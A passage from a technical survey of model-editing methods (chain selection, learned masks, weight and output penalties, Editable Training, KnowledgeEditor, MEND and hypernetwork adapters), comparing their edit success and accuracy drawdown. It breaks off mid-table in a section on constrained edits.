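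| Whole network | 3.8 | 2.29 |
| Chain 1 | 18.3 | 22.8 |
| Chain 2 | 7.7 | 1.85 |
| Chain 3 | 5.3 | 1.77 |
| Chain 4 | 4.76 | 1.99 |

The first chain is clearly the wrong place to edit. Early layers of image classifiers mostly detect simple patterns such as edges, which every later layer uses, so changing them affects nearly every image. With RMSProp, the other three chains give similar results. With plain gradient descent, editing the whole network did less damage than editing any single chain, so the best weights to edit depend on the optimizer, and the two should be tuned together.

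They also depend on the case. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, edited single layers of a ResNet-18 to correct predictions that depended on misleading features, such as a trigger planted by an attacker. The best layer varied from case to case. They explain this with a first-order argument. For a small edit to layer l, scaled by η,

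error after the edit ≈ error before − η × G_l

where G_l is how fast the error falls when the editor changes that layer. G_l depends on the input, so the layer with the largest value can differ between inputs, and no layer chosen in advance is sure to be best. But G_l ranks layers by how quickly an edit there fixes the case, and the layer with the fastest fix need not have the least drawdown.

In language models, edit success barely depends on the layer, so it doesn't help in choosing where to edit. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* tested three models with 7 or 8 billion weights, including 160 locations in Llama-3-8B, and reports near-perfect success almost everywhere after teaching each location the same 1,000 answers. Edits to early layers (roughly the third to the eighth) carried over best to rephrasings, while edits to later layers usually preserved general abilities best. One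 model, Qwen2.5-7B, was an exception and did best with an edit to layer 6. Tuning all the weights, or several layers together, damaged general abilities so much that the researchers dropped both options. They taught the 1,000 answers together, so these results are only a rough guide for a single edit.

### Learning which weights to edit in a vision transformer

Yang, Huang and colleagues trained a hypernetwork to choose which weights to fine-tune for each edit example. They edited ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that cuts an image into patches, represents each patch as a list of numbers, and passes the lists through 12 blocks. Each block contains an attention layer, which mixes information between patches, and a feed-forward network, which processes each patch separately through two fully connected layers.

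The search for which layers to edit began with 100 photographs of volleyball that the model had labeled "basketball". These were corrected one at a time by fine-tuning three consecutive feed-forward networks (1 to 3, 2 to 4, and so on up to 10 to 12), and the same was done with the attention layers. Editing attention layers hurt locality. Editing feed-forward networks 8 to 10 gave the best balance of generality and locality, so the method edits only those.

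These three networks still hold about a sixth of the model's weights, so the hypernetwork makes one yes-or-no decision for each row or column of a weight matrix instead of one for each weight. Each feed-forward network has 3,072 internal units and two layers, which gives 18,432 decisions in total. These decisions form the mask, which determines which weights the editor changes and which it freezes.

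**Training the hypernetwork.** Real mistakes with correct labels are expensive to collect, so they made artificial ones with CutMix, a technique that pastes a patch of one image onto another. The patch shifts the model's output probabilities, and the artificial edit has to restore the probabilities the model gave for the intact photograph. Each round of training works as follows:

1. The hypernetwork reads the model's features for the altered image and gives each row or column a score between 0 and 1.
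2. The editor takes five gradient steps on the altered image, multiplying each weight's change by its score.
3. The training loss is the KL divergence between the edited model's output on the altered image and the original output on the intact one, plus a penalty on the sum of the scores.
4. The hypernetwork's own weights are adjusted to lower this loss.

The penalty in step 3 pushes most scores toward 0, which gives a sparse mask. The loss uses no unrelated images, so the method protects locality only indirectly, by changing few weights. Training took about nine hours on one graphics card.

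For each real mistake, the hypernetwork computes the scores once. The editor then freezes every row or column that scores below a threshold ρ and fine-tunes the rest with RMSProp. At ρ = 0, this is ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights in the three feed-forward networks. Raising ρ freezes more weights, which improves locality but reduces generality. The tested settings fine-tuned between 12.4 percent and 0.83 percent of the model's weights. The owner can change ρ from edit to edit without retraining the hypernetwork.

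### How the learned mask performed

To test the method, Yang, Huang and colleagues collected 2,354 photographs from Flickr, mostly by looking for images on which ViT-B/16 disagreed with a stronger model. They sorted the photographs into 16 groups by type of mistake, such as jeeps labeled as half-tracks, and added 860 AI-generated images in the style of oil paintings and 1,092 with stage lighting. Each edit corrects the prediction on one image. Generality is the accuracy on the other images in its group, and locality is the share of 2,071 unrelated images on which the prediction stays right. They chose unrelated images near the model's decision boundary, where predictions flip more easily, so a loss of locality here overstates the drawdown on ordinary images.

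Most of the ten editors fixed nearly every edit example, so they differed mainly in generality and locality. The learned mask had the best trade-off between the two, both on ViT-B/16 and on a smaller model. LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to the attention layers, kept unrelated predictions stable but generalized poorly. KnowledgeEditor and MEND, which use a hypernetwork to generate the weight changes directly, had low locality on the photographs and generalized poorly to the AI-generated images. But they edited the last three feed-forward networks instead of networks 8 to 10, so the choice of layers may explain some of their disadvantage.

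A comparison with random masks tests whether the hypernetwork learned anything useful or whether any sparse edit would work. Random masks did about as well as fine-tuning with a penalty that pushes small weight changes to zero, but much worse than the learned masks when the edit covered less than 1.65 percent of the model's weights. The learned masks overlapped heavily for images with the same type of mistake and much less for other images, as expected if they select weights relevant to the mistake. Averaging the masks from two or three similar mistakes improved the results further.

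The benchmark barely tests whether an edit harms predictions on similar classes. Every image in the volleyball group shows volleyball and was labeled "basketball", so an edit that made the model answer "volleyball" for every basketball image would get a perfect generality score. The locality score would hardly change, because ImageNet has 1,000 classes and a set of 2,071 images contains about two basketball images if it covers the classes evenly.

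The learned mask did badly when Liu, Zhou and colleagues used it to correct whole sets of errors in medical models. On skin-lesion images, they report that it fixed 77 of 93 errors and lowered test accuracy by 28.4 points, while ordinary fine-tuning fixed all 93 and lowered it by 4.0 points. However, Yang, Huang and colleagues designed the mask for single edits and left batches to future work, and Liu, Zhou and colleagues were proposing a competing editor. The result is a reason to avoid using the mask on dozens of different errors at once, but it is little evidence of how well the mask corrects a single error.

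### Penalizing changes in weights or outputs

An editor can also leave all the weights free to move and add a penalty for moving them. The simplest penalty is the squared distance from the base model's weights. Elastic weight consolidation, a method developed to stop networks forgetting earlier tasks, multiplies each weight's squared change by an estimate of that weight's importance:

total loss = edit loss + λ × Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)²

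Here θᵢ⁰ is the weight before the edit, θᵢ is its current value, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The importance Fᵢ is usually the average squared gradient of the model's log-probabilities with respect to that weight.

On the third chain of the CIFAR-10 network, this penalty reduced the drawdown of plain gradient descent from 5.3 to 1.92 points without losing any edits. With RMSProp, it reduced drawdown from 1.77 to 1.24 points, but the success rate fell from 100 to 98.1 percent. Sinitsin and colleagues got a larger reduction, to 0.86 points, by training the network in advance to be easy to edit.

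The medical tests were much less favorable. On the skin-lesion images, fine-tuning with elastic weight consolidation lost 3.84 points of accuracy, compared with 4.04 without a penalty. On three other collections, it did slightly worse than no penalty. The plain squared-distance penalty gave the same accuracy loss as no penalty, to two decimals, on the skin lesions and several other collections. This suggests the penalty was too weak to affect the edits, so these results don't show what a well-tuned one could do.

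A penalty also has no effect on the first step of an edit, because the penalty and its gradient are both zero at the base model's weights. It can pull the weights back only on later steps, so it can act on two steps of a three-step edit and has no effect on an edit that succeeds in one step.

**Penalizing changes in outputs.** Instead of measuring how far the weights move, the editor can measure how much the model's predictions change on other inputs:

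total loss = edit loss + λ × average KL divergence between the base and edited models' outputs on other inputs

The other inputs don't need labels, because the base model's own outputs are the reference. But the editor has to run a batch of them at every step, and the penalty protects only the kinds of inputs in that batch, so the batch should include inputs that resemble the flawed case but whose predictions should stay the same. The penalty can also prevent the edit from succeeding, as it sometimes did in the GPT-Neo results from Mitchell and colleagues.

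### Why a small change in weights can have large effects

In a linear classifier with two weights, changing the weights by (0.3, 0.4) raises the score of a held-out input (3, 4) by 0.3 × 3 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.5. Changing them by (0.4, −0.3) moves the weights the same distance but leaves the score unchanged, because 0.4 × 3 − 0.3 × 4 = 0.

| Change in weights | Squared distance | Importance-weighted penalty | Squared change in score |
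| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0.3, 0.4) | 0.25 | 3.37 | 6.25 |
| (0.4, −0.3) | 0.25 | 2.88 | 0 |

The squared distance cannot tell the harmful change from the harmless one. The importance-weighted penalty (using 3² and 4² as the importances, up to a constant factor) barely can, because it treats each weight separately and misses that the two effects cancel. A penalty on outputs sees the difference directly. For small changes δ, the two penalties are closely related:

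average KL divergence ≈ ½ δᵀFδ

F is a matrix with one entry for each pair of weights. Elastic weight consolidation keeps only the diagonal entries and drops those that describe how two weights act together. It does this because the full matrix for a network with ten million weights would have a hundred trillion entries.

Distance between weights also depends on how a network is scaled. In a network with ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero, multiplying a layer's weights and biases by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 leaves every output unchanged. But adding 0.1 to a weight in the second layer then has ten times as much effect as before.

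The optimizer results are consistent with this. To first order, a plain gradient step is the shortest move that reduces the edit loss by a given amount. RMSProp generally moves the weights further for the same reduction, yet it did less damage when tuning the same weights.

In *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming*, Ropinski and Kranz (2026) gave language models tools to inspect an image classifier and change its weights directly, without gradients. One task was to move a bird species from one class to another. On ordinarily trained ResNet-18 networks, Claude Opus 5.5's typical change to the final layer had a length of 7.5, and test accuracy fell by 5.1 points. On networks trained in advance for editing, the typical lengths were only 1.4 and 1.6, but accuracy fell by 6.3 and 7.0 points. This isn't a controlled test, because the networks differ in more than scale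 and the smaller edits also succeeded more often. Still, it is a good reason not to accept an edit just because it barely changed the weights.

### Editing a confusion, a subgroup or a whole class

Much of the 2025 and 2026 work on image classifiers corrects a kind of mistake instead of a single case. The agents in the study by Ropinski and Kranz received five or eight example images with the desired label and 64 reference images whose predictions had to stay the same. Besides moving species between classes, they fixed confusions between two classes and errors on subgroups, such as sketches of one kind of object. Some results for Opus on ordinarily trained networks:

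| Request | Network | Success on new images | Change in test accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Move a bird species to another class | ResNet-18 | 51% | −5.1 points |
| Fix misclassified sketches | ViT-B/16 | 88% | −4.1 points |
| Fix a confusion between two of 30 classes | ResNet-50 | 45% | −1.0 points |
| Fix a confusion between two of 20 classes | ViT-B/16 | 62% | −0.2 points |

These success rates are for images the agent had not seen, so they measure something closer to generality than to success on an edit example. Opus and GPT-6 Astra, the other main editor, changed the weights of the final layer in 587 of 600 edits. Ropinski and Kranz also scored the network after each change an agent made. The first change brought most of the benefit but lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 points, and later changes recovered much of that loss. An editor that stops at the first success misses this recovery.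 An owner could attempt a similar repair by checking held-out images after the fix and taking further steps with an output penalty on those newly misclassified.

Class Vectors edit a whole class. Kim and Do (2025), in *Exploring and Leveraging Class Vectors for Classifier Editing*, start from a pretrained network and a version fine-tuned for a particular task. For each class, they average the features that enter the final layer, and subtract the pretrained average from the fine-tuned one:

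class vector = average features after fine-tuning − average features before fine-tuning

The vector approximates what the network learned about that class. Subtracting 1.5 times the vector from the features of images in the class makes the network forget the class. The editor can do this while the model runs, by shifting an image's features whenever they are similar enough to the class average. It can also build the shift into the weights by training a few of them until the class's features reach the shifted position. Kim and Do report that this can be done in under 1.5 seconds with a single image.

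On satellite photographs, the method reduced accuracy on the forgotten class from 99.9 percent to zero, and accuracy on the other classes only from 99.8 to 99.5 percent. Kim and Do argue that class vectors are nearly perpendicular to the features of other classes, which would explain the small side effects. The method worked less well on a collection of textures, where accuracy on the forgotten class fell from 73.5 to 13.5 percent. Accuracy on the other classes fell from 82.3 to 78.1 percent, or to 72.9 percent when the edit was built into the weights.

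The vectors can also correct errors that share a cause. For example, classifiers often mistake vehicles in snow for snowplows. Kim and Do computed one vector from snowy images of an object and another from ordinary images of it, and took the difference as a "snow" direction. Editing the weights of ViT-B/16 to remove this direction raised average accuracy on snowy images from 55.2 to 72.7 percent. An older method that matches images to the right features one by one reached 72.0 percent. Accuracy varied by more than 20 points between classes, so it is unclear whether the vectors work better.

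A class edit is a poor way to fix one case. If the final layer is linear, adding the same vector to the features of many images changes their class scores by the same amounts. Suppose an image is labeled A instead of B, and correcting it requires moving the gap between the two scores by 2 points. The same shift will also flip every other image that receives it and on which A leads B by less than 2 points, including images for which A was correct. Making the gun detector forget the class "pistol" would remove all its correct detections as well as its false alarms. Fine-tuning on the single image can at least use what distinguishes that image from the rest of its class.

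Sometimes the fault comes from moving the model to a new system rather than from the case or its class. In *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied vision models that had broken this way, for example because images arrived with their color channels in the wrong order. Fine-tuning on a few hundred labeled images often lowered the score further, whereas an agent that identified the fault could usually reverse it. If a detector starts making many new mistakes after a camera or software change, its owner should check how images reach the model before editing any weights.

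## Training a model or an editor in advance so that edits stay local

Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights and follows their gradient. An owner who expects to make edits can improve either the weights or the gradient in advance. In Editable Training, Sinitsin and colleagues train the model itself so that a few ordinary gradient steps will later correct a prediction without disturbing others. KnowledgeEditor and MEND keep the model fixed and train a separate network, a hypernetwork, to turn the edit example into a better weight change than the raw gradient.

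### Training the model to be easy to edit

Editable Training rehearses an edit at every step of ordinary training. It takes a training image, assigns it a random label, and runs the fine-tuning editor for up to 10 steps. It then discards the edited weights and adjusts the original weights θ to lower a sum of three losses:

total loss = L_base + c_edit × L_edit + c_loc × L_loc

- L_base is the usual training loss of the unedited model.
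- L_edit is whatever remains of the edit loss after the rehearsal, so it is zero if the edit succeeded.
- L_loc is the KL divergence between the model's outputs before and after the rehearsed edit, averaged over other images.

To lower L_edit and L_loc, training has to know how the original weights affect the edited ones. One plain gradient step gives θ′ = θ − α∇l(θ), where l is the edit loss. This is a differentiable function of θ, so by the chain rule

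gradient of L_edit with respect to θ = (I − αH) × gradient of L_edit with respect to θ′

Here I is the identity matrix and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the edit loss. For example, if the model had one weight and the edit loss were θ², a step with α = 0.1 would turn θ into 0.8θ. Raising the original weight by 1 would raise the edited weight by 0.8. An edit of several steps contributes one such factor per step, and training must store every step's intermediate results in memory. Training also adjusts the editor's step size α in the same way.

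Raising c_edit puts more weight on edits succeeding within the step limit, and raising c_loc puts more weight on keeping other predictions unchanged. If both are large, the model becomes easier to edit but loses some ordinary accuracy. Nearly every edit to an ordinary network already succeeds within 10 steps, so late in training L_edit is probably zero in most rehearsals and most of the added loss comes from L_loc.

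Sinitsin and colleagues tested the method on the CIFAR-10 network from their optimizer comparison:

| Training | Editor | Test error before editing | Drawdown (points) | Average steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | RMSProp, third chain | 6.30% | 1.77 | 3.11 |
| Editable, c_loc = 0.01 | RMSProp, third chain | 6.31% | 0.86 | 4.13 |
| Editable, c_loc = 0.1 | RMSProp, third chain | 7.19% | 0.65 | 4.76 |
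| Ordinary | Plain gradient descent, whole network | 6.30% | 3.8 | 3.54 |
| Editable, c_loc = 0.01 | Plain gradient descent, whole network | 6.34% | 1.42 | 3.39 |

With c_loc = 0.01, Editable Training halved the drawdown with essentially no loss of accuracy. The ordinary network's editor had also been tuned for low drawdown, so a better step size alone doesn't explain the gain.

For a single edit, the stronger setting (c_loc = 0.1) is worse than c_loc = 0.01. It reduces drawdown by another 0.21 points but raises the error rate before any edit by 0.88 points. Its error rate before editing (7.19 percent) is therefore higher than that of the network trained with c_loc = 0.01 after an average edit (at most 7.17 percent).

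It is less clear why the training works. In the ordinary network, edits to images of the same class changed the model's other predictions in similar ways. After Editable Training, these changes depended on the new label as well as the old one. Sinitsin and colleagues suggest that the network learns representations in which an edit affects fewer images of the edited image's original class.

### Preparing a model that is already trained

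Editable Training took about 2.5 times as long as ordinary training on CIFAR-10, which is a lot to pay for a large model. For ImageNet, Sinitsin and colleagues therefore started from pretrained networks and fine-tuned them for editability. They replaced L_base with the KL divergence from the pretrained network's outputs, so that the new network would keep the old one's behavior. This is a form of distillation, and it slightly improved accuracy by itself, so they also tested networks that had only the distillation. In some runs they added an extra block of two layers near the end of the network and edited only that. The average drawdown over 1,000 edits with random labels was:

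| Weights edited | Preparation | ResNet-18 | DenseNet-169 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Third chain | None | 3.89 | 5.20 |
| Third chain | Editable Training | 3.78 | 4.47 |
| Extra layers | Distillation only | 2.80 | 1.67 |
| Extra layers | Editable Training | 0.57 | 0.96 |

Editable Training hardly helped when the editor changed the existing layers of ResNet-18. With the extra layers, drawdown fell to 0.57 points, though some of that improvement came from the layers themselves and the distillation. The training itself reduced drawdown from 2.80 to 0.57 points on ResNet-18, and from 1.67 to 0.96 on DenseNet-169, a deeper network. An owner who prepares an existing classifier should therefore probably add layers for the editor to use. The preparation took under 48 hours on one graphics card, and each edit took less than 150 milliseconds.

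The results were better still for natural adversarial examples with their true labels. The pretrained network lost 4.54 points of accuracy per edit and the distilled one 1.62. Editable Training with random labels reduced the loss to 0.314 points. Sinitsin and colleagues reduced it further, to 0.146 points, by rehearsing more realistic corrections. They checked where the true labels of these examples usually fell in the model's ranking of classes, and drew the labels for rehearsed edits from the same ranks. On the 50,000 test images, the loss per edit was then 73 images, compared with 2,270 for the pretrained network. Rehearsing on 6,500 real adversarial examples did no better, at 0.167 points. A model's owner can therefore get most of the benefit without collecting real mistakes for training, as long as the invented labels are plausible.

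They also tried German-English translation, where the editor had to make a chosen translation more probable than 32 alternatives. They measured translation quality with BLEU, which scores overlap with reference translations from 0 to 100. Editable Training left the unedited model's score at about 34.8 and reduced the average drawdown from 0.76 to 0.35 BLEU. A smaller step size reduced it further, to 0.17. But they don't report results for an ordinarily trained model with the smaller step size, so the step size alone may explain the second reduction.

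### KnowledgeEditor: a separate network that proposes the change

Editable Training changes the model before anyone requests an edit, and cannot guarantee that its predictions will stay the same. *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (De Cao, Aziz and Titov, 2021) avoids this by training only an editor, called KnowledgeEditor. The editor takes the input, the model's current answer and the desired answer as text. For each weight matrix, it produces a mask that scales the entries of the fine-tuning gradient, an offset to add to the result, and a gate that can shrink the whole change toward zero. The mask and the offset are each an outer product of two vectors, which keeps the editor small. A version that didn't use the gradient learned far too slowly.

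The editor trains on many edits to make the desired answer probable while keeping the KL divergence on other inputs below a limit *m*. Whenever more than 90 percent of the edits succeed, training tightens the limit by multiplying *m* by 0.8.

De Cao and colleagues tested it on BERT-base, a language model with 110 million weights that they had trained to judge statements true or false. Each edit reversed one judgment.

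| Editor | Success | Success on rephrasings | Other predictions unchanged | Accuracy lost (relative) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning, all layers | 100% | 95.6% | 87.0% | 2.25% |
| Fine-tuning, first layer | 100% | 42.2% | 99.4% | 0.00% |
| KnowledgeEditor | 98.8% | 82.7% | 98.1% | 0.10% |
| KnowledgeEditor, trained with rephrasings | 98.5% | 95.3% | 98.6% | 0.24% |
| KnowledgeEditor, limit on weight change | 99.1% | 99.0% | 45.1% | 35.29% |

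Fine-tuning all layers changed 13 percent of the other predictions, though accuracy fell by only about 2 percent. Fine-tuning one layer preserved the other predictions, but the correction didn't carry over to most rephrasings of the input. KnowledgeEditor did well at both preserving other predictions and correcting rephrased inputs when its training included rephrasings.

The last row replaces the KL limit with a limit on how far the weights move, and more than half of the other judgments flipped. The figures are roughly what we would see if the edited model gave the new answer to every statement. This is the clearest counterexample so far to the idea that a small weight change means a small change in behavior, though a tighter limit might have done less damage.

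### MEND: transforming the gradient

MEND, the editor by Mitchell and colleagues, takes the gradient as input instead of the text. Because a fully connected layer's gradient is an outer product, MEND needs only its two factors, the input activations *u* and the output gradient δ. For example, if *u* = (1, 2) and δ = (3, −1), multiplying each entry of δ by each entry of *u* gives a gradient with rows (3, 6) and (−1, −2).

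MEND makes an edit as follows:

1. Run the base model on the edit example and compute the fine-tuning loss.
2. For each layer it may edit, save the vectors *u* and δ, and rescale their entries to comparable sizes.
3. Pass the two vectors together through a small network with one hidden layer, which returns two new vectors, *ũ* and δ̃.
4. Subtract α times the outer product of δ̃ and *ũ* from the layer's weights, where α is a step size learned for that layer.

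For text, each token has its own *u* and δ. MEND transforms each pair separately and adds up the resulting changes.

The transformation can make an edit more local. If another input enters the layer with activations *v*, the edit changes the layer's output for that input by −α(*ũ* · *v*)δ̃. Suppose *u* = (1, 2) and *v* = (2, 0). An ordinary gradient step changes the layer's output for the other input, because *u* · *v* = 2. If the small network returns *ũ* = (0, 2), then *ũ* · *v* = 0 and that output stays the same. The edit still changes the layer's output for its own example, because *ũ* · *u* = 4.

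During training, MEND sees an edit example, a rephrasing of it and an unrelated input. It computes the edit and then adjusts the small network to lower

0.1 × (−log probability of the desired answer to the rephrasing) + KL divergence on the unrelated input

The base model's weights never change during training, so MEND doesn't need the second derivatives that Editable Training uses. The small network starts by returning its input unchanged, so its first edits are ordinary gradient steps apart from the rescaling. On distilGPT-2, a text generator with 82 million weights, edit success fell from 86 to 27 percent without this starting point and to 2 percent without the rescaling.

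### Why MEND needs the two vectors

In a layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs, the gradient has 100 million entries. An editor that reads the whole gradient would be impossibly large:

| Editor for this layer | Weights in the editor |
| --- | --- |
| Linear map from the full gradient to a full weight change | 10,000 trillion |
| Linear map from the full gradient to two vectors | 2 trillion |
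| The same map, compressed through 100 intermediate numbers | about 10 billion |
| MEND's two-stage network on the vectors *u* and δ, with each stage compressed through 100 numbers | about 8 million |

(The figure of 100 is only for illustration.) MEND takes 20,000 numbers as input instead of 100 million, and those 20,000 determine the gradient exactly. It also uses the same network for all layers of the same shape, with a few adjustments for each layer.

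### How well single edits work

Mitchell and colleagues compared MEND with the two earlier trained editors and with fine-tuning, both with and without a KL penalty. Each cell below gives edit success, which includes rephrasings, and then drawdown, measured in accuracy points for the first four models and in perplexity for the last two.

| Model and task | Fine-tuning | With KL penalty | KnowledgeEditor | Editable Training | MEND |
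| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-base, fact-checking | 76%, <0.1 | 64%, <0.1 | 95%, 0.4 | 99%, 0.3 | >99%, <0.1 |
| BART-base, questions | 96%, <0.1 | 89%, <0.1 | 98%, <0.1 | 99%, <0.1 | 98%, 0.2 |
| T5-XL, questions | 58%, <0.1 | 55%, <0.1 | 3%, <0.1 | too large to run | 88%, 0.1 |
| T5-XXL, questions | 87%, <0.1 | 85%, <0.1 | 4%, <0.1 | too large to run | 89%, <0.1 |
| distilGPT-2, text | 29%, 0.94 | 17%, 0.06 | 25%, 0.60 | 93%, 0.09 | 86%, 0.23 |
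| GPT-J, text | 80%, 0.13 | 36%, 0.11 | 1%, 0.07 | too large to run | 88%, 0.03 |

BART-base has 139 million weights, T5-XL 2.8 billion, GPT-J 6 billion and T5-XXL 11 billion. MEND is the only editor in the table that works well on all six models. On GPT-J it beats fine-tuning on both measures, as it did on GPT-Neo. KnowledgeEditor fails on all the larger models. Mitchell and colleagues suspect that this is because translating text into weight changes is harder than transforming a gradient, and because KnowledgeEditor's one mask and one offset per matrix hold too little information. By contrast, MEND's change combines a separate piece for every token.

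On the largest model, though, MEND's edit success is only 2 points higher than plain fine-tuning's, and their drawdowns are equally small. Low drawdown on T5 may also be weak evidence that edits stay local. Mitchell and colleagues warn that these models might not have finished learning to answer questions. An edit could then act partly as extra training on the task, and the overall improvement would hide damage to particular answers.

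The comparison also favors the trained editors somewhat, because they were trained on thousands of edits of the same kind as the test edits, while fine-tuning involved no such training. Mitchell and colleagues also report scores on the validation set and used 500 examples from that set to decide when to stop training, which may have raised the scores a little. Editable Training scored better than MEND on both measures for distilGPT-2, so preparing the model can still be the better choice if there is enough memory.

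### Near misses that the training doesn't cover

MEND's examples of failure are more useful to a model's owner than its average drawdown. Mitchell and colleagues corrected the 770-million-weight T5-large to output Opel as the maker of the Astra. The edited model still gave Ford as the maker of the Mustang and Tesla as the maker of the Model S, but it now gave Opel as the maker of the Ford F-150 and the Volkswagen Golf, both of which it had right before the edit. After another edit, about who recorded *Thriller*, it gave Michael Jackson as the artist who recorded AC/DC's *Back in Black*.

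These errors follow from the training. MEND draws its unrelated inputs at random, so an edit about a car maker is almost never paired with a question about another car maker, and the KL term does little to keep those answers unchanged. Mitchell and colleagues suggest training with harder examples. For the gun detector, this would mean pairing each rehearsed correction of a harmless object with images of real pistols held in the same position, and penalizing any change in the output for the pistols. *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models* (2026) still uses MEND and trains it with only three unrelated inputs per edit. Choosing three inputs close to the edit would probably help more than adding random ones.

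### What the preparation costs

MEND's training set for text generation has about 68,000 edits. The edits don't have to correct real mistakes, because the editor learns how to make a change, not which changes are true. One of them changes Ursula K. Le Guin's birthplace from California to Ethiopia. For images, Yang, Huang and colleagues use CutMix composites for the same purpose.

With too few examples, trained editors do much worse. Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *EMSEdit*, showed this for two successors of MEND. Their remedy is to let the editor take two gradient steps per edit instead of one. They also replace the KL term, which took 29 to 43 percent of training time, with a penalty on the size of the weight change. In tests with 8,192 CounterFact edits at once, their editor succeeded more often than a KL-trained one but scored 12 to 21 points lower on questions whose answers should have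 stayed the same. The extra step may account for some of that loss. Even so, an owner who cares most about drawdown should be reluctant to drop the KL term. (Li, Ji and colleagues tested only batch and sequential edits, so the size of the effect on a single edit is unknown.)

Editable Training needs a lot of memory because it keeps a copy of the original model, to check that predictions stay the same, and computes gradients for all the weights even if the editor will change only a few layers. Mitchell and colleagues couldn't run it on any model with more than 2 billion weights, but they trained MEND on a single graphics card in less than a day, even for the largest T5.

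Faster edits are a weak reason to choose a trained editor. In the *EMSEdit* tests, MEND took 0.02 to 0.11 seconds per edit, and fine-tuning took only 0.14 to 0.31 seconds.

MEND learns from the activations and gradients of one model, so the editor needs retraining if the owner switches to a new version. Mitchell and colleagues raise the possibility of training one editor for several models, but they didn't try it. Even the first edit moves the weights away from those the editor trained with. MEND also succeeds less often when it makes many edits at once, and it fails badly over long sequences of edits. *HiEdit* (2026) and its predecessor RLEdit train their editors differently to handle such sequences.

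The results for single edits therefore apply only to the first correction made to a model. An owner who needs only one correction can hardly justify collecting thousands of practice edits and training a hypernetwork unless fine-tuning has already failed.

### Teaching the editor to carry a fact further

MEND is trained on rephrasings, so it learns to extend an edit only to rephrasings. *PropMEND* (Liu, Durrett and Choi, 2025) trains the same kind of editor on questions whose answers follow from the edited fact. It also gives the editor the full text of the fact instead of a question and answer, and edits lower layers than MEND, which edits the top three.

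To test this, they invented people and companies and linked them to real places and things. One edit tells the model that Adam Jacobson was born in the United States. The model should then be able to name the currency of the country where he was born, and its answer about the currency of the United States should stay the same. They made independent edits to Qwen-2.5-1.5B, after some extra training on questions of this kind:

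| Questions | Unedited | MEND | PropMEND | Fact added to the prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Implied by the edit, familiar entities and relations | 8.0% | 12.3% | 64.0% | 63.1% |
| Implied by the edit, unfamiliar entities and relations | 9.1% | 10.9% | 17.7% | 51.9% |
| Should stay the same, familiar | 91.2% | 87.1% | 93.6% | 86.2% |
| Should stay the same, unfamiliar | 91.1% | 86.2% | 85.8% | 81.5% |

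"Familiar" here means that the real entities and the relations had appeared in the editor's training. PropMEND matched putting the fact in the prompt on familiar cases, and the model's other answers improved slightly. On unfamiliar cases, most of the gain disappeared and accuracy on answers that should stay the same fell by 5.3 points. In a version that edits fewer layers, success on familiar implications fell from 56.7 to 10.6 percent when Liu, Durrett and Choi switched the training questions back to rephrasings.

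A larger editor trained on more data didn't solve the problem. It has 3.4 billion weights, more than twice as many as the model it edits, and reached 98.5 percent on familiar implications but only 17.8 percent on unfamiliar ones. The editor seems to learn particular kinds of implication, not a general way of drawing consequences. An owner should therefore measure both success and drawdown on kinds of edits the editor wasn't trained on.

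### Editors that no longer use a gradient

Several editors from 2026 again read the text, as KnowledgeEditor did, but don't use the gradient. *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) passes a document through the frozen language model and feeds each layer's activations to a hypernetwork. The hypernetwork returns a LoRA adapter, which has two thin matrices per layer. The model adds the product of these two matrices to one of that layer's weight matrices.

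The hypernetwork learns to produce adapters that make the base model answer questions as if the document were in its prompt. For each question, training lowers the KL divergence between the adapted model's answers without the document and the base model's answers with it. After training, the hypernetwork produces an adapter in one pass, which takes less than a second. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, a small adapted model reached 82.5 percent of the score it gets with the passage in its prompt.

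This method lets the owner correct a wrong answer by writing a sentence or a page instead of choosing a single input and output. But the training loss has no separate term for unrelated inputs, so it doesn't directly protect the model's other answers. The owner would have to measure the accuracy drawdown before relying on the method.

*SHINE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar hypernetwork around the frozen model's own weights, which reduces the number of new weights to train. *Internalizer* (2026) addresses the dependence on one base model by sharing most of its hypernetwork across base models, with only thin input and output layers specific to each. It adapts DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has 284 billion weights, far more than any model in the MEND tests. On unseen documents, the adapted model predicted 84.9 percent of tokens correctly, about 22 points more than the base model.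 That score uses teacher forcing and measures recall of the document's text, so it doesn't show that a corrected answer would stay correct in use. The paper presents the system as a basis for further training.

Generated adapters may also have side effects. In *Latent Merger*, Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) found that the adapters *Doc-to-LoRA* and *SHINE* generate for different documents are much more similar to each other than fine-tuned adapters, which are nearly perpendicular. Part of each generated adapter may therefore depend little on the particular document. If that part changes answers to unrelated questions, every edit will change them in the same way, and testing a few dozen edits should reveal it.

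*Latent Knowledge Scalpel* (2025) limits side effects more directly. Its hypernetwork replaces the model's internal representation of a named entity while the model runs, and the model processes inputs that don't mention an edited entity as it did before. For Llama-2-7B, the hypernetwork takes up only 64 megabytes. The method can't help with the Kenwood footage, because there is no named entity to detect.

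## Calculating the smallest weight change that fixes the case

Fine-tuning and trained editors lower a loss, which usually corrects the prediction but doesn't have to. An editor can instead make the correction a condition on the new weights and use a solver to find the smallest change that meets it:

minimize the size of Δ, subject to: score of the desired label − score of every other label ≥ m

Here Δ is the list of weight changes and m is a small margin. If the scores are linear in the weights and the size of Δ is the sum of the absolute values of its entries, this is a linear program, so a solver finds the exact optimum or proves that there is no solution. The conditions can also require the predictions on chosen inputs to stay the same.

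The earlier classifier, which starts from weights (1, −1) and constant 0, shows why that option matters. Suppose every listed "yes" input must score at least 0.1 and every listed "no" input at most −0.1.

| Inputs listed as conditions | Smallest change (two weights, constant) | Total change | (1, 2), should be yes | (2, 3), should be no | (1, 4), should be no | (2, −1), should be yes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
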